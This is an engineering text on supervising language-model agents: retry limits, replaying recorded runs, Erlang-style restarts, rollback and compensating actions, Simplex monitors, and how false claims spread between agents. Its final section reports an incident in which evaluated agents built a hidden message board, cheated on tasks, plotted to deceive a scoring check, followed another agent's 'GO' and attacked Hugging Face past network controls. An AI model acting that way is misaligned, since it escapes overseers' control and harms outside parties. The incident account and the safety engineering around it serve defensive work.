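Retrying with a model from another developer changes more than retrying with a new seed. Suppose two models each fail to repair 20% of reported bugs. If their failures are independent, 4% of the bugs will be left unrepaired by both, but if the second model fails on half of the bugs that the first can't repair, that figure rises to 10%. The builder can measure this overlap by running both models on the same old bug reports and counting the bugs that neither can repair.

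In the mixed case above, a third attempt by the same model succeeds 27% of the time. Another model is the better choice for that attempt if it solves more than 27% of the reports on which the first model has failed twice. The other model's overall score isn't enough to determine this, because these reports are probably harder than average.

There is reason to expect different models to fail on some of the same cases. In Dip and colleagues' tests, several models often reported a suspect number even after a warning, so they shared a weakness, though not necessarily on the same questions. Anthropic compared people with its auto mode on individual commands, and the testers did worse on the commands that auto mode had missed. If some commands are hard for both people and a model to judge, two models trained on similar text could easily have more failures in common.

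A different model also needs its own tests, because it may format its tool calls differently or be easier to mislead with a prompt injection. A supervisor that switches to it only after failures uses the less familiar model on the hardest cases.

### Recording a run and replaying it

Variation between runs makes retries useful, but it also makes failures harder for an engineer to explain. Suppose a customer complains on Friday that the assistant told him on Tuesday that his bug was fixed when it wasn't. The engineer runs the same e-mail through the system and gets a correct repair. The failure that reached the customer was a Heisenbug in Gray's sense.

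One of the older designs for backup processes that Gray describes offers a partial solution. The operating system saves every message to and from a process, and if the process fails, a backup receives the same messages and arrives at the same state. This works only if the handler always produces the same result from the same state and messages. Gray objected that the method seemed to send a lot of data to the backup.

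A process that includes a model doesn't meet this condition. Pathak points out the problem in Temporal, a system that runs long sequences of steps and can replay them for debugging. Replay relies on the same actions producing the same result. Unless the builder takes extra measures, that fails when step six depends on what a model wrote in step five.

The usual extra measure is to treat the model as something outside the program. The harness records each of the model's outputs as if it were a message from another computer. During a replay, the harness doesn't call the model. It reads the next recorded output and continues from there. The ordinary code around the model then behaves exactly as it did on Tuesday, provided the session log contains everything that could have influenced it:

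- the full context sent to the model at each call, and the output that came back
- the result of every tool call, including errors
- the order in which messages from different processes arrived
- any times and random numbers that the harness used
- the versions of the harness, its settings and the model

The replay must not repeat side effects, so the harness has to read the recorded result of each tool call instead of making the call again. Otherwise the customer would get Tuesday's wrong reply a second time.

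In the example, the replay might show that the harness cut off a long test report before passing it to the model, and that the missing part contained the failed test. The model therefore had no information about the failure. The engineer can fix the harness and use the same recording to confirm that it now sends the whole report.

The recording is unreliable from that point on, because the model's next recorded output was a response to the shortened report and nobody knows what it would have written after reading the full one. Continuing with the old outputs would show a run that did not happen. A good replay tool therefore compares each new request with the recorded one. At the first difference, it either stops or calls the live model and marks everything after that point as new.

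Replay doesn't explain the model's choice either. If the recorded context contained the complete test report and the model still returned "fixed", replaying the recording will return that answer every time without showing why the model gave it or whether it would give it again. To find out whether it would, the engineer can send the recorded context to the live model 20 times. If 18 of the answers are wrong, the fault is persistent and more retries would probably have failed too. If only one is wrong, Tuesday's run was probably bad luck. Even if all 20 answers are right, the failure rate could still be as high as about 15%, and the provider may have changed the model since Tuesday.

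The recordings need protection because they contain customers' e-mails and parts of the company's code. An engineer who replays a run on a laptop takes that data out of the system meant to contain it. A hostile e-mail in a recording is harmless while the old outputs are played back, but it can take effect again if the engineer sends the recorded context to a live model. That test should run in a copy of the system that has no access to real mail or credentials.

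## Restoring state and undoing actions after a failure

A recording helps an engineer diagnose a failure days later, but the supervisor has to respond when the failure happens, usually before anyone knows the cause. It has six options.

| Option | What the supervisor does | When it suits the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Starts the worker again with the same task | The model service didn't answer |
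| Restart with changes | Adds or removes information, or uses another model | The bug report left out the comma |
| Roll back | Returns files or records to an earlier version | The worker has damaged its copy of the repository |
| Hand over | Gives the task to a simpler program | A standard acknowledgement can replace the reply for now |
| Escalate | Passes the task to a higher supervisor or a person | Three repairs have failed |
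| Stop | Ends the work and accepts no more | Replies are going to the wrong customers |

### Which processes to restart

In Erlang, each supervisor has a restart strategy. Suppose it starts the processes *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ in that order, and *c*ᵢ terminates. According to Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour*, a page of the current documentation, the main strategies restart these sets:

- One for one: {*c*ᵢ}
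- One for all: {*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ}
- Rest for one: {*c*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ₊₁, …, *c*ₙ}

When a process fails under the "rest for one" strategy, the supervisor stops any processes that started after it and are still running, in reverse order. It then restarts the failed process and those later ones in the original order. This strategy suits processes that depend only on those that started before them.

Each process also has a restart type. A "permanent" process always restarts, a "transient" one restarts only after an abnormal exit, and a "temporary" one never restarts. The default is permanent, which would be wrong for a code worker that exits after each repair, because the supervisor would restart it on a job it had already finished.

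The code worker and its sandbox should restart together. If the sandbox dies, the worker's context describes edits that no longer exist. If the worker dies, its replacement is left with a half-finished repair. *SWE-Residual* (2026) gives an idea of how harmful that can be. It took tasks that three coding agents had completed from a clean start and gave them to the same agents with leftover work in place. The agents failed 62 to 81% of the time. These figures overstate the effect somewhat, since an agent that succeeded once by luck might also fail on a second clean attempt.

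Noticing damaged state only slightly improves an agent's chance of recovering from it. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), agents that operate desktop programs resumed work from states that their own earlier errors had damaged. They completed the task in 15.6% of the runs in which they recognised the error and 12.2% of those in which they didn't. Discarding the sandbox is therefore usually safer than having the next worker clean it up.

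### Limits on attempts, money and repeated causes

An Erlang supervisor also limits how often it restarts its processes. If it makes more than *R* restarts within *T* seconds, it terminates all its processes and then itself. The defaults are *R* = 1 and *T* = 5.

A worker that fails every *d* seconds exceeds this limit only if *R* × *d* is less than about *T*. Ordinary software with a persistent fault may crash within milliseconds of starting, so the limit stops it almost immediately. A code worker might make model calls for 30 seconds before it fails. With *R* = 1 and *T* = 5, the supervisor would restart that worker indefinitely, because 1 × 30 is greater than 5. At an assumed $0.50 per attempt, 120 attempts an hour would cost $60.

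The Erlang documentation describes a similar mistake: setting a limit of 10 restarts per second, which lets a process restart 10 times a second until someone intervenes. These restarts fill the log with crash reports, and each restart of a model also costs money.

A longer period is only a partial solution, because some repairs fail in 30 seconds and others after an hour. A period long enough for the slow ones would also count unrelated failures on different bug reports together. Counting attempts separately for each report makes more sense.

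We can choose the number using the earlier example, in which the code worker fails on 20% of first attempts and 5% of reports are impossible for it. We assume the checker accepts every correct repair and 10% of wrong ones, regardless of how hard the report is.

| Attempt, after the checker has rejected all earlier ones | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Share of accepted repairs that are correct |
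|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2% | 98% |
| 2 | 63% | 3.7% | 94% |
| 3 | 27% | 7.3% | 79% |
| 4 | 6% | 9.4% | 38% |

An accepted repair from the fourth attempt is more likely to be wrong than right, so it makes sense to allow at most three attempts here, and an employee should look closely at any repair from the third. The numbers will differ for other systems, but the builder can calculate them from the same two measurements, the failure rate on old reports and the checker's miss rate.

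Three attempts cost $1.50 per report if only one part of the system retries. If the harness tries each step three times, its supervisor restarts the harness up to twice, and a higher supervisor restarts that whole group up to twice, a report can use 27 attempts and cost $13.50. Erlang's documentation warns that limits multiply across levels like this. The system also needs a daily spending limit, because an attacker or a faulty form could produce thousands of reports. A company that receives 40 reports a day could set the limit at $60, which covers three attempts for every report.

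A limit on repeated causes catches faults unrelated to any particular report. Suppose the test run normally times out on 2% of reports. The chance of three or more timeouts in the next 20 reports is about 0.7%, so if that happens, the test server has probably broken. The supervisor should then stop handing out reports and notify someone. The limit only works if ordinary code writes the exit reasons, because a model might describe the same timeout in three different ways.

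### Passing the problem upwards

When an Erlang supervisor shuts down because it cannot correct an error, the supervisor above it either restarts it or shuts down too. *Supervision Principles*, a page from an old Erlang manual, explains that each level passes up the errors it cannot correct because a higher level might be able to. This works for corrupted state, because each higher level restarts a larger part of the system and so clears more of that state. But a larger restart doesn't help with a bug report that the support assistant cannot handle, and it interrupts the work on every other customer's e-mail. The assistant's supervisor should set the report aside for an employee and continue with the rest.

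In *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, Zhu (2026) proposes rules for a whole organisation of agents. Like Pathak, Zhu separates faults that are worth retrying from those that need someone with more authority. A fault that affects several groups stops all work. Each escalation includes a claim about what happened, the evidence for it, a level of confidence and the cost so far. Under these rules, the support assistant would send the employee the customer's e-mail, the three rejected changes and the test results that ruled them out.

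Zhu also lets a monitoring agent halt any single task and a reviewer halt a group, but only a person can halt everything. The system allows at most *N* restarts within a period *T*, and the prototype sets *N* to 3. Zhu has run only small-sample tests and makes no general performance claim, so these rules are reasonable starting points rather than findings.

### When a restart is worth it

Restarting a worker that has triggered an alarm can interrupt a run that was about to succeed, a risk that doesn't arise if the worker has already crashed. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) shows that the alarm's accuracy doesn't determine whether restarting is a good idea.

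With the same monitor, restarting flagged runs can raise or lower the success rate, depending on how often the new attempts succeed. Suppose 50 of 100 runs would fail, and the monitor correctly classifies 90% of both the failing and the successful runs. It flags 45 runs that would fail and 5 that would succeed, and the supervisor restarts all 50. If none of the new attempts succeeds in the remaining budget, the success rate falls from 50% to 45%. If 80% of them succeed, it rises to 85%.

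Jain and Vedam also studied 194 runs of a coding agent on 19 problems from SymPy, a mathematics library. With one model, restarting after 16 calls seemed to raise the success rate by 2.29 points, but the whole gain came from a single failed run. With another model, restarting lowered the success rate by 42.29 points. None of their 103 comparisons between restarting and continuing provided enough evidence to certify either choice. One reason is that they had few runs of each task, but most builders will have even fewer.

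Smaller interventions can also do harm. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent outdated information during simulated household tasks, then continued each run from the same point with and without a new observation of its surroundings. The new observation made some failing runs succeed and some successful runs fail. A trained rule for deciding when to provide it raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33% and never intervened when the agent's information was correct. A builder can have a supervisor run the same paired test on copies of the sandbox before letting it interrupt real repairs.

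### A known good state for a context

An Erlang worker restarts from a state its programmer chose and tested, but a model's working state is its context, and nobody has tested that particular text.

Suppose the code worker reads an old comment that gives the wrong folder for the export code. It spends 40 steps in that folder, learns along the way that only names with a comma fail, and then its harness crashes. Replaying the session log into a new context restores the finding about commas, but also the misleading comment and the 40 steps of reasoning based on it. Starting with a clean context removes the comment and the reasoning, but the worker also loses the finding.

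Restoring a recent checkpoint may not remove the error. In Wang and colleagues' failed runs, about two thirds of the run typically passed between an error and its symptom. If the harness saves a checkpoint after every tenth of such a run, the last six or seven checkpoints before the symptom all contain the error.

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) makes a theoretical case for starting clean. It assumes that an attempt succeeds 76.1% of the time in a clean context, but only 11.3% once a failed attempt has contaminated it. With three attempts, the chance of at least one success is

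1 − 0.239³ ≈ 98.6% with a clean context each time

1 − 0.239 × 0.887² ≈ 81.2% with the same context throughout

The clean restart solves about 21% more tasks. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and the calculation assumes that every task is equally hard, which overstates the benefit of repeated clean attempts.

Jain and Vedam tried discarding the conversation while keeping the agent's files, and gave the agent an automatically generated summary of their state. This did not improve results, so the old conversation was probably not the main problem in those runs. But they tested only one simple way of rebuilding a context.

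Resets work better when the builder knows exactly what a fault damages. *AEROS* (2026), which describes a software architecture for robots, tested this by making an alignment step fail half the time. Of 100 trials, 49 succeeded without a retry, 79 with one retry, and all 100 when the system also reset the alignment before planning again. There is no such reset for a mistaken belief somewhere in a model's long context.

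Zhu proposes a compromise in which the new worker starts with a clean context, the last accepted checkpoint, evidence of the error from outside the model, and a narrower task. For the export bug, ordinary code can put together the customer's report, the current files and the failed test for "Sales 1,2", leaving out the first worker's explanations because they may be wrong. The new worker then doesn't have to rediscover the comma problem, and the old explanations can't send it to the wrong folder.

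### Recovery in Managed Agents and other running systems

Anthropic's Managed Agents keeps the session log outside the parts most likely to fail. If a sandbox container fails, the harness treats this as a failed tool call and passes the error to Claude. If Claude retries, the service can create a new container from a standard recipe. If the harness fails, a new one uses the session's identifier to fetch the log and continues from the last event.

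The harness can put the whole log into the new context, but Anthropic says it can also select parts of the log, go back to just before a particular event, or transform the events first. If a summary omits a detail, the harness can recover it only if the original messages were stored. Someone still has to decide which events to leave out of a selective replay. Anthropic gives no figures for how often a resumed session finishes its task.

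OpenAI's Agents SDK can also restore a lost container from its last snapshot, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution*. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that ran under Erlang supervisors for 23 days. The supervisors handled 714 model timeouts and several crashes without human help, and the system can rebuild its state from append-only logs. This is good evidence that supervision handles timeouts, though it comes from one agent with one operator.

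*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that watch cameras and sensors for months. A model writes each agent's code, and a supervisor restarts only the agent that crashed, with its saved state. If an agent keeps crashing, the supervisor keeps restarting it but waits longer each time, up to an hour, because the outages behind the crashes usually end. With these waits, a worker that had cost $60 an hour would cost about $0.50. If an agent's code doesn't compile, Wactorz reports this to the user instead of restarting the agent.

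In the published demonstration, a user asks for an agent that counts people on camera and divides the count by zero when it reaches 10. Restarting this agent with its saved state would cause the same error, because the count would still be 10. After three errors in four seconds, the system sends the code and the error message to a model, which rewrites the code. The agent keeps its count and continues to 11 and 12.

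The repaired agent no longer does the division the user asked for. Kasnesis and colleagues write that "a repair restores liveness, not intent." Their demonstration is a single run that cost $0.13, and they haven't measured how often such repairs work. If the code worker could rewrite its own checks this way, it might remove the condition that stops it and count that as a recovery.

### Snapshots and what they cost

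*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context from the outside world. A harness can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can restore the outside world only in part. The files in a sandbox belong to the outside world but are easy to restore, because a snapshot can save them together with the running programs.

*DeltaBox* (2026) measured snapshot times in existing sandboxes, finding 0.84 seconds in CubeSandbox and 1.07 seconds in E2B. The agent had to wait during each snapshot, so taking one at every step of a 40-step repair would add 34 to 43 seconds. A simpler method saves only copies of the files, then restarts the agent and repeats its earlier actions after a failure. Restoring this way took 14.2 seconds, about half of it spent repeating actions. If one repair in five needs a restore, this averages under 3 seconds per repair, plus the time to save the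 copies.

The support assistant could therefore save only the files for most steps and take a full snapshot before a risky one. Repeating actions is acceptable inside its sandbox, which has no network connection, but not if they also change something outside it.

Restoring a snapshot can also restore permissions that were already used. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes attacks in which a restored agent repeats an old action or uses an approval a second time. If a programmer approves one merge and the snapshot includes the record of that approval, rolling back after the merge can make the approval look unused. The repository gateway should therefore keep approval records, outside anything a worker's supervisor can roll back.

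### Actions that are safe to repeat

A restart does not unsend an e-mail, and the supervisor may not know whether the first attempt sent it. If the mail server accepts the reply but the connection breaks before its confirmation arrives, the mail gateway receives an error even though the customer already has the message. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that an error from a remote service doesn't prove that nothing happened.

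Some actions are idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting a ticket's status to "fixed" is idempotent, but adding a comment is not. Other actions can be made safe to repeat if each request carries an identifier and the receiving service returns the earlier result when it gets the same identifier again. The receiving service has to support this, because a record on the sender's side can't make another organization's mail server discard duplicates.

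Without that cooperation, the mail gateway has to choose whether to log a message as sent before or after sending it. If it logs first, a crash between the two steps means that the customer gets no reply, while sending first can lead to two replies. A duplicate acknowledgement does little harm, so the gateway can send acknowledgements before logging them. It should log a refund before issuing it and have an employee check any refund whose outcome is unclear.

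A restored worker that uses a model may phrase the same reply differently. If the identifier depends on the text, the second version looks like a new message. *ACRFence* (2026) logs every irreversible tool call and has a small model compare later calls with the log. If a new call has the same purpose as a logged one, the system returns the recorded answer without acting again. If something important has changed, such as the recipient, it blocks the call. The support assistant doesn't need a second model for this, because it can use the number of the customer's original e-mail as the identifier.

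### Compensating actions and delayed commitment

Some actions can't be reversed exactly, but a second action can repair most of the damage. A saga (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) divides a long job into steps *T*ᵢ, each with a compensating action *C*ᵢ. If the job fails after *k* steps, the system runs *C*ₖ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

Suppose the support assistant opens a ticket, stores a change on a branch and then fails. It then undoes these steps in reverse order, deleting the branch before closing the ticket, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

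*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this idea to agents. SagaLLM works out the compensating actions when it creates a plan, and STRATUS has an "undo agent" with a stack of the actions carried out so far. But SagaLLM relies on a model to find the right compensation and its inputs, and according to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), the model can get either wrong. Recovery would then depend on the same kind of component that has just failed. The support assistant has only a short list of actions, so its builder can write the compensations by hand.

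| Action | Remedy after a failure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Edit files in the sandbox | Restore a snapshot or discard the sandbox | Nothing |
| Store a change on a branch | Delete the branch | Copies, and the effects of any automatic build |
| Promise a fix that isn't coming | Send a correction | Plans the customer made because of the promise |
| Reveal Halden's discount | None | The competitor knows |

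*Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies agents' actions by reversibility and explicitly addresses disclosure. A tool's own description isn't a reliable guide to its class. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, allows tool descriptions to include hints that a tool is read-only or destructive, but its specification cautions that these hints are untrustworthy unless their source is trusted. The builder should therefore assign the classes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes assigning them in advance and requiring explicit authorisation for any action that has no compensating step. It also notes that when several agents act at once, undoing one agent's work may disturb another's.

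The alternative is to delay the effect. *Atomix* (2026) groups the actions that belong together and releases them only when no earlier work on the same resource can still arrive. In the support assistant, the mail gateway could hold each reply until 15 minutes after a programmer accepts the change. If an alarm arrives before then, the supervisor deletes the unsent draft, and no apology to the customer is needed. The builder can choose the delay by measuring how long after a reply alarms usually arrive. Delay doesn't work where the next step needs the effect, for instance when the assistant needs a customer to answer a question before it can continue.

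Few systems offer a way to restore state or undo actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined included a way to roll back.

### The Simplex design

An aircraft or a car can't delay its next movement for 15 minutes. The established approach for such vehicles is the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains its three parts: a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network and normally operates the vehicle; a safe controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify; and a monitor that selects which of the two is in control.

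The monitor needs the set of states from which the safe controller can still keep the system safe. It leaves the learned controller in charge only if every state the system could reach before the next check is in that set.

Take a car that approaches a wall at 20 metres per second. The safe controller brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs

20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 33.3 metres

The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Before the next check, the car could travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 34.3 metres, so the monitor has to take over when the wall is about 36.4 metres away. Even a perfect monitor would be too late at 30 metres. The calculation doesn't depend on the neural network, so the guarantee holds for any network, including one that an attacker has substituted for the original.

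The guarantee depends on how hard the vehicle can brake. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the monitor has to take over at 53.5 metres. If the engineer always assumes a wet road, the monitor takes control from the better driver too early on dry days. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for mobile robots with a system that calculates the safe region for current conditions while the robot runs. The system can also switch between several safe controllers. It stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

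The monitor also needs accurate obstacle positions. If it gets them from a neural network that misses a wall, it lets the car continue. Redundant copies of the same network don't help, because they share its faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex design to perception, with more cooperation between the learned and safety components.

*GURU* (2026) applies Simplex to language-model agents in engineering. A rules engine sits between the agents and a validated program that can take over, such as a solver. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the general principle as separating capability from authority. The safe controller must be able to keep the system safe, but it doesn't have to do everything the learned one does.

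For the support assistant, the safe controller could be a program that sends "We have received your message, and a colleague will reply." It can take over at any time until the model's reply is sent, so sending that reply takes the system out of the safe set. The monitor is the difficult part because it would have to recognise a reply like the one about Halden. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes a similar gate for changes to cloud infrastructure, acknowledges that its judgment of meaning remains probabilistic.

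### When the supervisor fails

Bugs in a supervisor can disable every limit it enforces. An Erlang supervisor finishes handling one crash before it reads the next message. In many frameworks for other languages, supervisors do several things at once to stay responsive. In *Supervision Without Blocking*, Uwejan and Dogdu (2026) catalogued 24 classes of defect in their own framework and three others written in Rust. Eight of these classes arose because the supervisors did not handle events one at a time, as Erlang's do.

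If a worker crashes and someone orders it to stop before the supervisor has processed the crash, the supervisor can record an intended stop and not count the crash. A worker could then keep crashing without using up its restarts. A late report about a dead worker can also cause the supervisor to treat the worker's healthy replacement as dead. In the support assistant, two mail workers could then answer the same customer.

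Uwejan and Dogdu redesigned their framework to remove all 24 classes of defect, and some of its 241 tests fail if the fixes are taken out. The tests can't rule out defects that nobody has catalogued. The redesigned framework also can't stop a worker that never hands control back to it. A model's harness should therefore run as an operating-system process, which the kernel can kill.

Even with Erlang's order, a supervisor that dies and restarts loses any workers it added while running. The support assistant starts a worker for each e-mail, so some customers would get no answer. The supervisor's attempt counts would also reset to zero. The new supervisor therefore has to read the counts and the unfinished tasks from the session log before it starts anything.

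Workers can also keep running after their supervisor stops, as Uwejan and Dogdu found when a supervisor was forced to abort. A model in that state could continue to spend money and send messages. Zhu's design limits this with leases, which are permissions that expire. The support assistant's gateways and its connection to the model could refuse any worker whose lease the supervisor hasn't renewed in the last ten minutes. A worker that spends $60 an hour could then spend at most $10 after the supervisor stopped, even if nobody noticed.

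## How failures spread between isolated processes

Stopping or restarting a worker deals only with that worker, and its failure may already have reached others. A failure can spread between isolated processes by four routes.

| Route | Example in the support assistant | Effect of isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Exit signal | The sandbox dies, and the code worker linked to it terminates too | Delivers the signal on purpose |
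| Shared resource | A looping code worker uses up the limit on model calls | None, unless the builder divides the resource |
| Content of a valid message | The mail worker invents a detail in a bug report | Delivers the detail unchanged |
| Undeclared channel | A code worker leaves a note where another one finds it | Blocks only the channels the builder thought of |

Builders want failures to spread through links between processes, because an engineer can read the links in the code and predict how far a crash will reach before a supervisor traps the signal. But a silent failure sends no signal, so everything that depends on the worker keeps running.

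Processes with separate memory may still share a kernel, a disk, a daily budget or a limit on model calls. Suppose the model provider allows the company 60 calls a minute. A code worker stuck in a loop can use nearly all of them, so the mail workers get errors. Their harnesses retry, which adds more calls. The supervisor receives failure reports from several workers at once and may restart them all, even though only the code worker has a fault.

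The third route, false statements in messages, is the hardest to close. Erlang copies the data in a message, but copying doesn't correct false statements. Suppose a customer complains that exports fail, and the mail worker writes in the bug report that they have failed "since Tuesday's update", which the customer never said. The checker confirms that the report has the right form, and the code worker uses up its budget searching Tuesday's changes. Isolation has worked as intended, since it is designed to let messages through. The code worker may also repeat the invented date in its own words and add reasons for it, so the next reader gets a claim that looks better supported than the original. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an error typically travelled five hops before anyone could see the damage.

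An undeclared channel can be any place where one worker can write and another can read, such as file names or a list of recently downloaded packages.

### Whether agents correct or repeat each other's errors

Three studies from 2026 measured how false claims travel through the messages of language-model agents, with conflicting results.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a moved data source into the first agent's instructions. They counted an agent as infected if its output repeated or relied on the notice, but not if the agent rejected it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent became infected. Some of these systems had an agent that reviewed the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

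The first agent had good reason to accept the notice, since agents are supposed to follow their instructions, but the later agents had only the first agent's claim to rely on. In separate tests, Xie and colleagues sent false claims as ordinary messages. In LangChain, one of the frameworks, a bare false claim corrupted the result in at most 3.3% of cases, but presenting the claim as company policy raised this to at least 85%.

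Their model of the spread resembles models of infectious disease. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the false claim after round *t*, then

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × (1 − Πⱼ(1 − *βs*ⱼ(*t*)))

The product covers all agents *j* whose output agent *i* reads. *β* is the chance that reading the claim once leads an agent to adopt it, and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops it again. While few agents hold the claim, it grows if

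*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*

The matrix *A* records which agents read which others, and its spectral radius, *ρ*(*A*), measures how strongly the connections feed back into each other. If five agents all read each other, *ρ*(*A*) is 4.

In the best fit to the experiments, *β* ranged from 0.37, when all agents talk to each other, to 0.92, in a chain. *δ* was never above 0.025, so agents almost never gave up a claim they had adopted. The growth condition can mislead a builder about a strictly one-way chain, where *ρ*(*A*) is zero. The condition never predicts growth there, but the claim can still pass from each agent to the next until all of them hold it.

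Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (*Hallucination Cascade*, 2026) found the opposite trend. They ran 500 chains of agents on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote an improved answer. In chains of three, the average score for false or unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents may have removed some true statements along with the false ones.

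The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the model reading a claim can check it. A model may have learned enough about photosynthesis in training to recognize a wrong answer, but its training won't cover whether a particular company has moved its data. Nor will it cover the invented date in the bug report, so another model's opinion won't help much, but the code worker could run last week's version and find that the export failed then too.

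Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to predict a whole system's response from measurements of its individual agents. Their method, REPA, runs each task twice, once normally and once with an added error, with everything else the same. Another model scores how much each agent's input and output change between the two runs. REPA uses these scores to estimate how strongly each agent passes on a difference. It then multiplies the estimates along each path and adds the results where paths meet.

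Suppose one agent passes on 0.8 of a difference to two others, which pass on 0.5 and 0.25 to an agent that combines their work without changing it. The predicted difference in the final answer is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.6

The full method does this with matrices, because it tracks four kinds of error that can turn into one another.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models in six layouts, including chains, votes and debates. REPA's predicted ranking of the most sensitive set-ups had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. Giving retrieved documents to the agent that REPA identified as the weak point raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and used 16% more tokens. The comparison was with no retrieval, so some of the gain may have come from the documents rather than from choosing the right agent. REPA measures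 how a system responds to errors that researchers add, so a builder still has to find out how often the system makes errors of its own.

Jamshidi and colleagues tested only chains, but the other two studies found that the layout of the connections and the place where an error enters both matter. Xie and colleagues give the clearest example. In LangGraph, a false claim that started with the central coordinating agent spread to 100% of the system, compared with 9.7% when it started with an ordinary worker. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. A check is therefore most useful on a model that summarises every agent's work for the others, because an error there does the most damage.

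All three studies took the connections between agents as given. They mostly used questions and analyses with known answers, and they ran their agents without a supervisor to restart them. The studies therefore can't show how errors spread when workers share a service or find new ways to reach each other.

### Estimating the spread

A builder can make a rough estimate with much simpler mathematics. Suppose the company adds a notes file in which code workers record what they have learned about the repository. Each wrong note reaches three later workers, and each of them adopts it with a probability of 0.4 and repeats it in a note of its own. On average, every wrong note causes

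3 × 0.4 = 1.2

more. After ten rounds, a single error has led to about 32 wrong notes, including the first.

Now suppose a check stops half of the wrong notes before anyone reads them. Each one then causes only 0.6 more, and the total over all rounds is

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5

Stopping just over a sixth of the notes would prevent growth. But a check that stops a fifth still leaves a factor of 0.96 and a total of 25, so the builder should aim for a factor well below 1. Reducing the number of readers also works. If only one later worker reads each note, the total is about 1.7 even without a check.

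If a builder plants one wrong note and it disappears, that is only weak evidence that errors won't spread. If each note has three readers, and each reader of a wrong note has a 0.4 probability of writing another, a wrong note causes 1.2 more on average, but about 56% still die out on their own. If the three readers use the same model and always make the same decision, 82% die out, and ten such tests in a row would all look harmless 14% of the time.

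These figures apply only if each note reaches workers that do not yet hold the false belief. In a small system, the growth ends sooner because every worker soon holds it.

### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, many agents at OpenAI found an unplanned way to communicate with each other. OpenAI was testing them with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret code. Each agent worked in its own container, with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact the others.

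The isolated containers could all reach Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, many workloads used the same login. Artifactory could connect to the internet to fetch packages, and it kept some of what the agents wrote, which gave the containers shared storage.

On May 12, an agent that was missing a file wrote a note to the service asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

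On July 4, the agents' traffic brought the service down, so the failure also spread through a shared resource. The security team removed the shared login and rebuilt the service, which erased the board. The people leading the response did not realise what the board meant, and the evaluations resumed on July 7. A day later, agents had found another way to leave messages.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated this second board with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there by July 13. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents were posting. Agents needed only the permissions for installing packages to write to the board. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, for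 which they first had to get past the network controls.

A false belief helped drive the attack. Many agents had already found the secret codes by cheating, but they had read that the scoring program would also check how they found them. OpenAI's version made no such check, but the belief spread on the board, and hundreds of agents worked on ways to deceive the check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

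Goals spread in the same way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. A few agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments from a single coordinating agent, either directly or through others.

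These counts are approximate. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol agents for much of the analysis because there were more than a thousand very long records, and it expects some errors remain. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack.

A board is much worse than a chain of workers because, by the earlier calculation, a message that 1,200 agents can read keeps spreading if more than one reader in 1,200 passes it on. Removing the board would have limited the spread, but a check that stopped half of the messages would hardly have mattered.

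### What was missing and what changed

At first, the main weakness was the package service rather than the containers. The service did not separate one agent's activity from another's. It also had an internet connection, so taking control of it gave the agents internet access they were not supposed to have.

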